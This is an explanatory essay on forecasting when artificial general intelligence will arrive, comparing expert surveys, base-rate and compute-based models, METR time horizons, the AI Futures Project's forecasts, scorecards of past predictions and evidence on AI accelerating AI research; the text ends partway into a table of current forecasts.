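An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the answers for 2023 are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point out two differences between the questionnaires. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about such a job, they may well have given later dates.

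A system that wins at Go doesn't meet a standard that covers every task. But each survey respondent decides privately how much such a win should affect their forecast, so the survey results reflect what AI researchers believe about narrow systems, whether or not those beliefs are sound.

### How the question and the arithmetic change the answer

Half the respondents were asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach a given probability, and the other half were asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers. The first group's median answer for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 20 years. The second group's median probability of HLMI within 20 years was only 30 percent, and it reached 50 percent only at 40 years. After curve fitting, the 50 percent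 point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second.

Researchers with a settled forecast would give about the same answer whichever way the question was asked. Most researchers probably work out a forecast on the spot, and the numbers in the question influence their answer.

Grace and colleagues combined the answers in three steps:

1. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to them, which gives that person's probability for every year.
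2. For each year, they took the average of everyone's probabilities.
3. They reported the year in which this average reached 50 percent.

The second step matters most. If five experts put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 1, 2, 5, 60 and 90 percent, the average is about 32 percent but the median is 5 percent. Adamczewski used medians, merged the questions about tasks and occupations, and got 2073 from the same 2023 answers. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, but he is much more confident that readers should see how far the experts disagree. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1 to 60 percent for automation by 2048.

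Grace and colleagues also asked respondents what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own fields had covered during their careers. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years. This method is the most vulnerable to the first-step fallacy, because it assumes that respondents know what fraction of the distance has been covered.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Panellists usually give a range as well as a central estimate,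 and explain their reasoning in writing. About half the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that defined AGI as a commercially available system meeting two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
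- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

A footnote gives a different standard, which is to exceed the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panellists who had this standard in mind would reasonably choose a later date.

Someone also has to decide whether a system meets the definition. The institute asked experts for the chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year if this happens. The median expert answered 80 percent and 2050. The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, so it leaves out the 20 percent chance that it won't. Including that chance, the probability of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. It reaches 50 percent when the forecast that assumes agreement reaches 62.5 percent, sometime between 2050 and 2065.

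Metaculus instead defines AGI by tests that anyone can check. Its question has four conditions, including a long Turing test and a robot that assembles a complicated model car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls this definition "not great". A machine might pass the tests and still be poor at much else.

### A base rate for ambitious projects

Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know what someone should expect who knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and had not succeeded. In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), he treated each year as one attempt. He chose the chance of success in the first year by looking at a reference class, a set of comparable cases, such as other ambitious goals of scientific fields and the proofs of famous conjectures. His central figure was 1 in 300. Each failure then makes the next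 attempt look slightly less promising:

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (300 + number of failed years)

After 65 years without success, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1 in 365. The chance of no success in the following 16 years is 364/365 × 365/366 × … × 379/380, which simplifies to 364/380. That leaves about a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson also tried counting researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years, which gave higher probabilities because both were growing quickly. His overall estimate was 8 percent.

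This method does not consider what narrow systems have achieved. AlphaGo's victory and an AI system's failure on a reading exam have the same effect on the calculation, since each happened in a year without AGI. That made the method a useful check on enthusiasm, but it can't account for progress. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar version gives a 2.6 percent chance of it arriving in the next ten years, less than it would have given in 2016. Forecasters now use such base rates mainly as a starting point, which they adjust for what AI systems can do.

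### Counting computing power

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, published the most influential forecast of this kind, "Biological Anchors", in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then estimated when somebody could afford it, given growing budgets, cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms. She based the computation estimate on comparisons with the brain. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, it performs about 10^24 by the age of about 30. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution might have performed 10^41. Cotra gave most weight to figures between these extremes, based on how much training a neural network of brain-like size would need.

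Her median date was about 2050. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) object that she assumed, without demonstrating it, that enough computation for a brain would produce AGI. They add that modest changes to the biological figures move the date by decades. They report that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year. Even at fivefold growth a year, going from the lifetime figure to the evolutionary one would take 24 years.

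The lower figure, for a human lifetime, has already proved insufficient for AGI. Meta used nearly 4 × 10^25 operations, about 40 times as many, to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, and the result was not AGI. Cotra had given the lifetime figure little weight.

This method uses narrow systems only as evidence of how much computation costs and how efficiently algorithms use it. Davidson extended the approach in 2023 with a model in which AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of that research itself. Newer forecasts keep this feedback but rely mainly on measurements of what models can do instead of comparisons with brains.

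### METR's time horizon

The most widely used measurement comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It isn't the time the model itself spends, which is usually much shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

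1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses estimates instead.
2. The model attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which it crosses 50 percent.

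In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50 percent horizon and β describes how steeply success falls with task length. For p = 0.8 the middle term is 1/4, so the 80 percent horizon is always shorter than the 50 percent horizon. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of roughly 16 hours but an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.84. Extending the same curve gives a 99 percent horizon of about four minutes, although METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them.

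*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists most of the earlier values. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report on METR's November update for the latest one.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
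| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The recent values are very uncertain. METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the test had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed, rather than measured, how long people need for them. METR (2026) had enlarged the set of tasks in January, but the newest models could already do most of them. By May, METR was calling estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds much longer tasks, though its full title still includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

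### From a horizon to a date

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can turn them into dates:

date = today + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

In December 2025 the longest horizon, GPT-5.2's, was about 6 hours. A work month is about 160 hours, and log₂(160 ÷ 6) is 4.7, so models needed 4.7 more doublings to reach a one-month horizon. At one doubling every seven months, the average since 2019, they would get there in 33 months, in September 2028. At the faster recent pace of one every four months, they would get there in 19 months, in July 2027.

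Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, measured this change of pace, with a doubling time of 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Faisal gives the current figure as about 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold increase each year. Starting from 40 hours in December 2026, the formula now gives:

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
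|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (160 hours) | 2.0 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | August 2028 | Spring 2030 |

The faster rate gives the same month for the first target as it did a year ago, because horizons have kept to it.

The formula does not specify what horizon would amount to AGI. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* chooses six months. It expects models to reach that horizon in early 2028 and argues that they would then roughly double the speed of research inside AI companies, with broadly human-level AI following in 2028 or 2029. The early 2028 date is an extrapolation, but the rest is a judgement about what the ability to complete long software tasks would make possible.

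Almost all the tasks are in computing, so the old worry about narrowness applies here. METR found that time horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Test tasks and office work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from METR's measurements about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic, because a program can score them, they involve no cooperation, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also objects that the times for humans to complete the tasks come from a small and biased sample. METR concedes much of the first objection. It also says its times probably overstate what an expert would need, because its contractors lack the background of someone who does the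 job every day.

There is now evidence from real work to compare with the test. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives OpenAI's figures for research tasks that its staff handed to AI agents:

| Time a person would need | Completed in March 2026 | Completed by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

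On METR's test, a model with a 40-hour horizon and a curve like Mythos Preview's would complete about 90 percent of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at about half that rate. They scored 79 percent at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing the software that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. The figures clearly support the first claim. If we take the midpoint of each range, METR's formula puts the agents' 50 percent horizon at about 0.9 hours in March and 2.4 hours in the autumn, far below 40 hours.

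The case for slower growth is less clear. Those two values imply a doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than on the test. However, Naam finds much slower growth at 80 percent reliability. OpenAI also warns that staff may have delegated different tasks as the agents improved. If those tasks were harder, the figures understate the progress.

A real-world horizon 17 times shorter than the test horizon is only about four doublings behind, or 15 months at the current pace. If real-world horizons also double more slowly, the delay keeps growing.

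### From coding to research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses time horizons as one input to a larger model. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and two colleagues described it in *AI Futures Model: Dec 2025 Update*. It has three stages:

1. **Coding.** The model links time horizons to "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. It estimates when the horizon will be long enough for an automated coder, a system that could replace all the programmers at an AI company.
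2. **Research judgement.** Someone still has to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results, a skill the group calls "research taste". A system that also matches the best people at this is a superhuman AI researcher.
3. **Feedback.** Better AI researchers make algorithms more efficient, which produces better AI researchers. The limited supply of chips for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas both slow this down.

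The second stage is necessary because faster coding alone has a limited effect on the speed of research. If coding is half the work of research and AI makes it 20 times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/20), or about 1.9. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research. The group's own equations are more elaborate, but the same kind of limit applies whenever AI speeds up only one task.

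Past horizons and the growth of computing power are measured, but four of the most important inputs are judgements: the horizon an automated coder needs, whether each doubling is easier than the last, how quickly research taste improves, and how fast ideas get harder to find. Kokotajlo and Lifland enter different values into the same model and get different dates.

Evidence on some of these inputs began to appear in late 2026. OpenAI's staff said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, which suggests that research taste lags behind coding. But one specialist credited an agent with important ideas, and another doubted that the human advantage would last. METR also investigated Anthropic from the inside. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities there were advancing about twice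 as fast (1.3 to 3 times) as before October 2025, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. The AI Futures Project then moved its dates much earlier.

In this model, a system that was superhuman only at AI research would still be narrow, but it could build general systems. A sceptic who accepts everything Etzioni wrote about Go must therefore still explain why AI would not become superhuman at AI research, or why such a system would not lead to general AI.

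### Multiplying the steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a very different result by listing everything that would have to go right. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), they required AI that could do nearly all human work, including physical work, at or below human cost. They gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

| Required by 2043 | Probability |
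|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| A massive expansion of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |
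| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

This method lets forecasters account for narrow systems explicitly, since a critic of current AI can enter low numbers for algorithms and learning. It also requires forecasters to consider obstacles, such as war, that trend lines leave out.

The usual objection is that the steps are not independent. If a forecaster gives each of five technical steps a 50 percent chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. But suppose technology advances quickly in half of all possible futures, where each step has a 90 percent chance, and slowly in the other half, where each has a 10 percent chance. Each step still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of all five is now about 30 percent.

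Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made each probability depend on the earlier steps for this reason, but that is hard to do in practice. If people invent AGI that learns faster than they do, it could help cut its own running costs and design robots, so the later probabilities should be a good deal higher than they first appear. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result, which would make the product of the probabilities too low.

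Their definition also accounts for much of the low figure. The first row covers only whether the algorithms will exist by 2043, and these two sceptics put that chance at 60 percent.

### Which disagreements produce the spread

Sarma and colleagues reviewed these methods for RAND in April 2026, using language models to draft most of the text. They found that part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. A computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right, because the economist is dating the consequences of AGI rather than its arrival. The review itself slips at one point, describing HLMI as doing most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard than the one AI Impacts used. Forecasters have since added more milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz separates AI that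 can fully automate AI research from AI that can do all digital work.

But Sarma and colleagues also found that people with the same definition, training and data still reach very different dates. They group them into four positions:

| Position | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Scaling up current methods will be enough, with small improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Current methods need some targeted new ideas | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
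| Deep learning has fundamental limits | 2050s or later |
| AGI may come soon, but the economy will change slowly | 2040s or later, for the economy |

The first three rows differ mainly over whether current methods are enough to reach AGI, which Sarma and colleagues call arguably the central disagreement. The argument about narrow AI depends on the same question. Sarma and colleagues wrote that the best evidence would be strong performance on truly unfamiliar tasks by models trained at much greater expense. GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC Prize's games five months later is evidence of this kind, though the games are small.

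Disagreement about how fast AI spreads explains the last row. Factories took decades to become more productive after adopting electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster, so users' impressions are a poor guide to economic effects. The speed of adoption doesn't affect when AGI is first built, unless slow sales reduce the money available to build it.

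The remaining disagreement is over how much AI will speed up its own development. This affects the date of AGI if the speed-up begins before AGI arrives, as the AI Futures Project expects. Sarma and colleagues complained that the most useful data were available only inside AI companies. METR's investigation at Anthropic has since provided some, but the two sides disagree most about possible bottlenecks, and Anthropic removed the analysis of those from the published version.

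## How have the forecasts turned out, and where do they stand now?

For most of the history of AI, the best-known failed forecasts came from optimists who expected machines to take over human work much too soon. Since about 2020, forecasters have more often underestimated the pace of progress, at least in software. Sceptics still have the better record on robots and on AI's effects on the economy.

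### Promises that came too early

In a 1965 book, Herbert Simon repeated his forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. They still can't. Simon had co-written the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in logic. Etzioni recalled in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), that people had taken this program as a sign that human-level intelligence was near. He thought the excitement over GPT-3 repeated that mistake. He was right about the Logic Theorist, but GPT-3's successors now solve famous open problems.

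In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of the 2012 image classifier, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists, and American training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025. Classifiers became very good at spotting particular abnormalities on scans, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs and discuss the results with other doctors. Hinton had inferred the future of a whole occupation from success at one part of it, the mistake Etzioni and Brooks warned about.

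Driverless cars are also well behind the carmakers' promises for 2020. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, according to Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a good forecasting record. In 2021 he wrote an imagined history of the years to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten judged that it could almost pass for a garbled account of what happened.

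The group first moved its forecasts later. Observer (2026) reports that in February 2026 the group estimated actual progress at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace and moved its forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Those years match the group's median dates for an automated coder, an easier milestone than AGI, so Observer seems to have confused the two.

By April the forecast dates were moving earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's time horizons had been doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut moved his date earlier, but it was a judgement and did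 not rest on any new measurement of what an automated coder requires. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that actual progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

Two reversals in a year show how much these dates depend on the latest few months of data, though there is nothing wrong with revising a forecast in both directions as evidence comes in.

### Etzioni's warning signs

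In his February 2020 article, Etzioni named four developments that would be early warnings and said that game-playing was not one. He called the four developments canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints his article in full with a critic's comments.

| Warning sign | What Etzioni asked for | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that set their own learning problems | Deciding what to learn, then collecting and labelling the data | Partly met |
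| Self-driving cars | Driving at the human level | Partly met |
| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, considering complications and consulting colleagues, across a wide range of cases | Partly met |
| Limited Turing tests | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Met |

The conversation test is the clearest case. Etzioni had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit in his carry-on because it was too large, and Alexa did not know what to do. But research models had scored above 90 percent on such sentences the year before, so he was testing a consumer product that lagged behind the field. In the Stanford interview he also said that a serious Turing test should begin with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In 2023, GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile on both main parts of the SAT. He also wanted the machine to make the same mistakes as people, which tests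 imitation more than ability.

Etzioni's interviewer thought the first sign in the table was the best one, and Etzioni agreed that it would probably take more than ten years. Less than seven years later, models can do parts of it, though people still decide most of what is worth learning. The Absolute Zero system invented its own programming puzzles, but its researchers chose the subject and provided the means of checking answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeed at launching training runs 35 percent of the time. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports a 29 percent success rate for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

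Waymo's cars drive without anyone at the wheel, but staff elsewhere send them instructions when they can't determine what to do. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, describes a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, which human drivers treat as stop signs, and often requested confirmation from a person before proceeding. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

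The best evidence on forecasts about doctors comes from trials. In a 2025 *Nature* study by Google researchers, actors playing patients consulted either a model called AMIE or a primary care doctor by text message. Specialists who read the conversations rated AMIE higher on most measures, including diagnosis. But the text format favored the model, and none of the consultations required a physical examination.

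Etzioni said in the interview that if none of these things happened, human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. One has happened and the other three are under way, so by his own rule he should now expect it sooner. He also wrote in his article that there would be "ample time" between the first of these events and human-level AI. The critic pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with calling the same events signs that AI is close.

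### Marcus's five tasks

In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus, with help from Davis, offered him a $100,000 bet and listed five things he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them, but he never took the bet. The list is still useful because Marcus fixed it in advance.

| Task | December 2026 |
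|---|---|
| Watch a film and say accurately who the characters are and what drives them | Partly met |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters | Largely met |
| Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not met |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or with a non-expert's help | Partly met |
| Convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Largely met |

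The word "reliably" makes the task about novels hard to judge. Models can take in a whole novel at once and discuss it well, but they still sometimes invent details. The same is true of films, where they also have to follow pictures and sound for two hours.

Sumner's conversion of 535,000 lines of code far exceeds the required 10,000, but he is an expert and the model had an existing program to work from. The code must also be "bug-free", a standard that most human programmers would miss at 10,000 lines.

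Models can handle computer-checked mathematics on a large scale. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This one case doesn't quite complete Marcus's task, which covers arbitrary published proofs, including ones in fields where Lean's library has little to build on.

Marcus could already have lost or could be ahead, depending on how strictly the results are judged. Three years remain, and the kitchen task is the only one that AI looks unlikely to complete by then.

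### Brooks's yearly scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks, a sceptic, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and he promised to mark them every year until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. By his own account, they have held up "pretty well", and where he was wrong he was mostly too optimistic.

| Prediction | Brooks's date | December 2026 |
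|---|---|---|
| A widely accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Partly met |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | Not before 2028 | Not met, as he predicted |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | Not met, as he predicted |
| A robot that carries parcels from a van into a house | Not before 2028 | Not met, as he predicted |
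| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030 | Not met so far |

Brooks marked the three predictions for 2028 as correct in August 2026, about 18 months early. Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in one year to prove him wrong. No one had demonstrated a robot that could repeatedly do even one task that elderly people need help with, such as getting out of bed. He had also expected no laboratory demonstration before 2026 of a robot that could find its way around almost any American home, and in August he said he still hadn't seen one. He has some authority on home robots, since a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

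Brooks marks some of his other predictions generously. He counts language models as his "next big thing", though he admits he had no idea it would be them. They fit the date he gave better than his description, since he predicted something beyond deep learning and language models are a form of it. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo's passengers do this now. Brooks argues that such services are not what the industry promised, because people intervene remotely. That is a reasonable criticism of the promises, but a less sympathetic marker would count his prediction as wrong.

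The form of Brooks's predictions also helps him. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never, so a forecaster who chooses slow-moving subjects will score well. Brooks chose subjects that depend on machinery, regulation and customers. He explains that new ideas, hype, deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people make mistakes when they assume one will move as fast as another. His record supports his views on deployment but is little evidence of how fast software can improve.

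### Eighteen months of forecasts

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the most useful recent assessment of the optimists' forecasts. It compares his own and other people's forecasts with what happened.

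| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

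Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most, and he had not expected a score of 97 percent until 2030. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly. According to Todd, when they promised something within six months, a reader who expected it to take six to eighteen months would have done quite well.

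In 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", with abilities like those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027, which is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a checkable claim and gave it about a 6 percent chance of coming true. So far, AI's results have reached that level in mathematics but not in most other fields.

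The forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The median answer was about 2054. A model from OpenAI solved the one about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that, and the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast progress of this kind in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

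Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed a rate between the old one and the new one, but the faster rate continued. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a test can look nearly impossible a year or two before models master it. It is easy to make the same mistake with any broad test on which machines score very low.

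Todd and most others correctly predicted no large change in output or employment by now. Observer points out that 5.7 percent of recent American graduates were unemployed in late 2025, compared with 4.4 percent of the workforce, which may be an early effect of AI on junior office jobs. Todd's forecast that the leading companies would reach a combined $225 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

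Todd had an interest in the result, since his scoring vindicates an essay that critics had attacked. Most of the forecasts he scored also concern benchmarks and revenue. But they include his own failures, and the errors in the forecasts about mathematics are too large to be explained by which forecasts he chose. Anyone who uses expert surveys as a reason to expect AGI late should allow for how much experts have recently underestimated the pace of progress in what AI can do. The same correction does not necessarily apply to forecasts of how fast AI will change the economy.

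### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Several groups have moved their forecast dates because they think AI is already helping to improve AI. The three leading American companies have published conflicting evidence on whether it is.

The most dramatic speed-up is at Anthropic, where METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, based on 11 weeks inside the company. The main public evidence for this estimate is an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Zvi, the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI.

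Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months but had little confidence in that finding because it had changed its mind several times during the visit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping.

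Other figures from Anthropic are harder to interpret:

- **Staff estimates.** Employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats this as very weak evidence. The programmers in its 2025 trial had also misjudged how much AI was helping them.
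- **Lines of code.** Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates that this would make researchers more than twice as productive if each line were as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and models often write more code than a task needs.
- **Who leads the work.** Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&amp;D Work* reports that Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. People still supervised it.

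OpenAI's researchers use AI just as eagerly. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. To keep the agents for three months, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. But progress has sped up much less than at Anthropic. On OpenAI's similar index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17 percent more than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates since late 2024.

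Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's article "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed the unusual strength of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

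Some of this conflict comes from the choice of baseline. METR compared Anthropic's latest year with a period that may have been slow. OpenAI was measured against Epoch AI's general rate of 14 points a year, which covers only the time since late 2024, when progress across the industry had already sped up. Anthropic may also really be ahead, since METR's estimate includes unreleased models stronger than any on sale. Steady growth in the index doesn't prove that AI contributes nothing. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a company might need AI's help just to keep up its old pace.

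Some speed-up at Anthropic is likely, but its size is very uncertain. It surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had predicted fairly fast progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders cannot check the larger figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

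### Current dates

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published its sharpest revision so far. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, also moved its date, as the Defense One journalist Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported. These are some of the main forecasts:

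| Forecaster | When made | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
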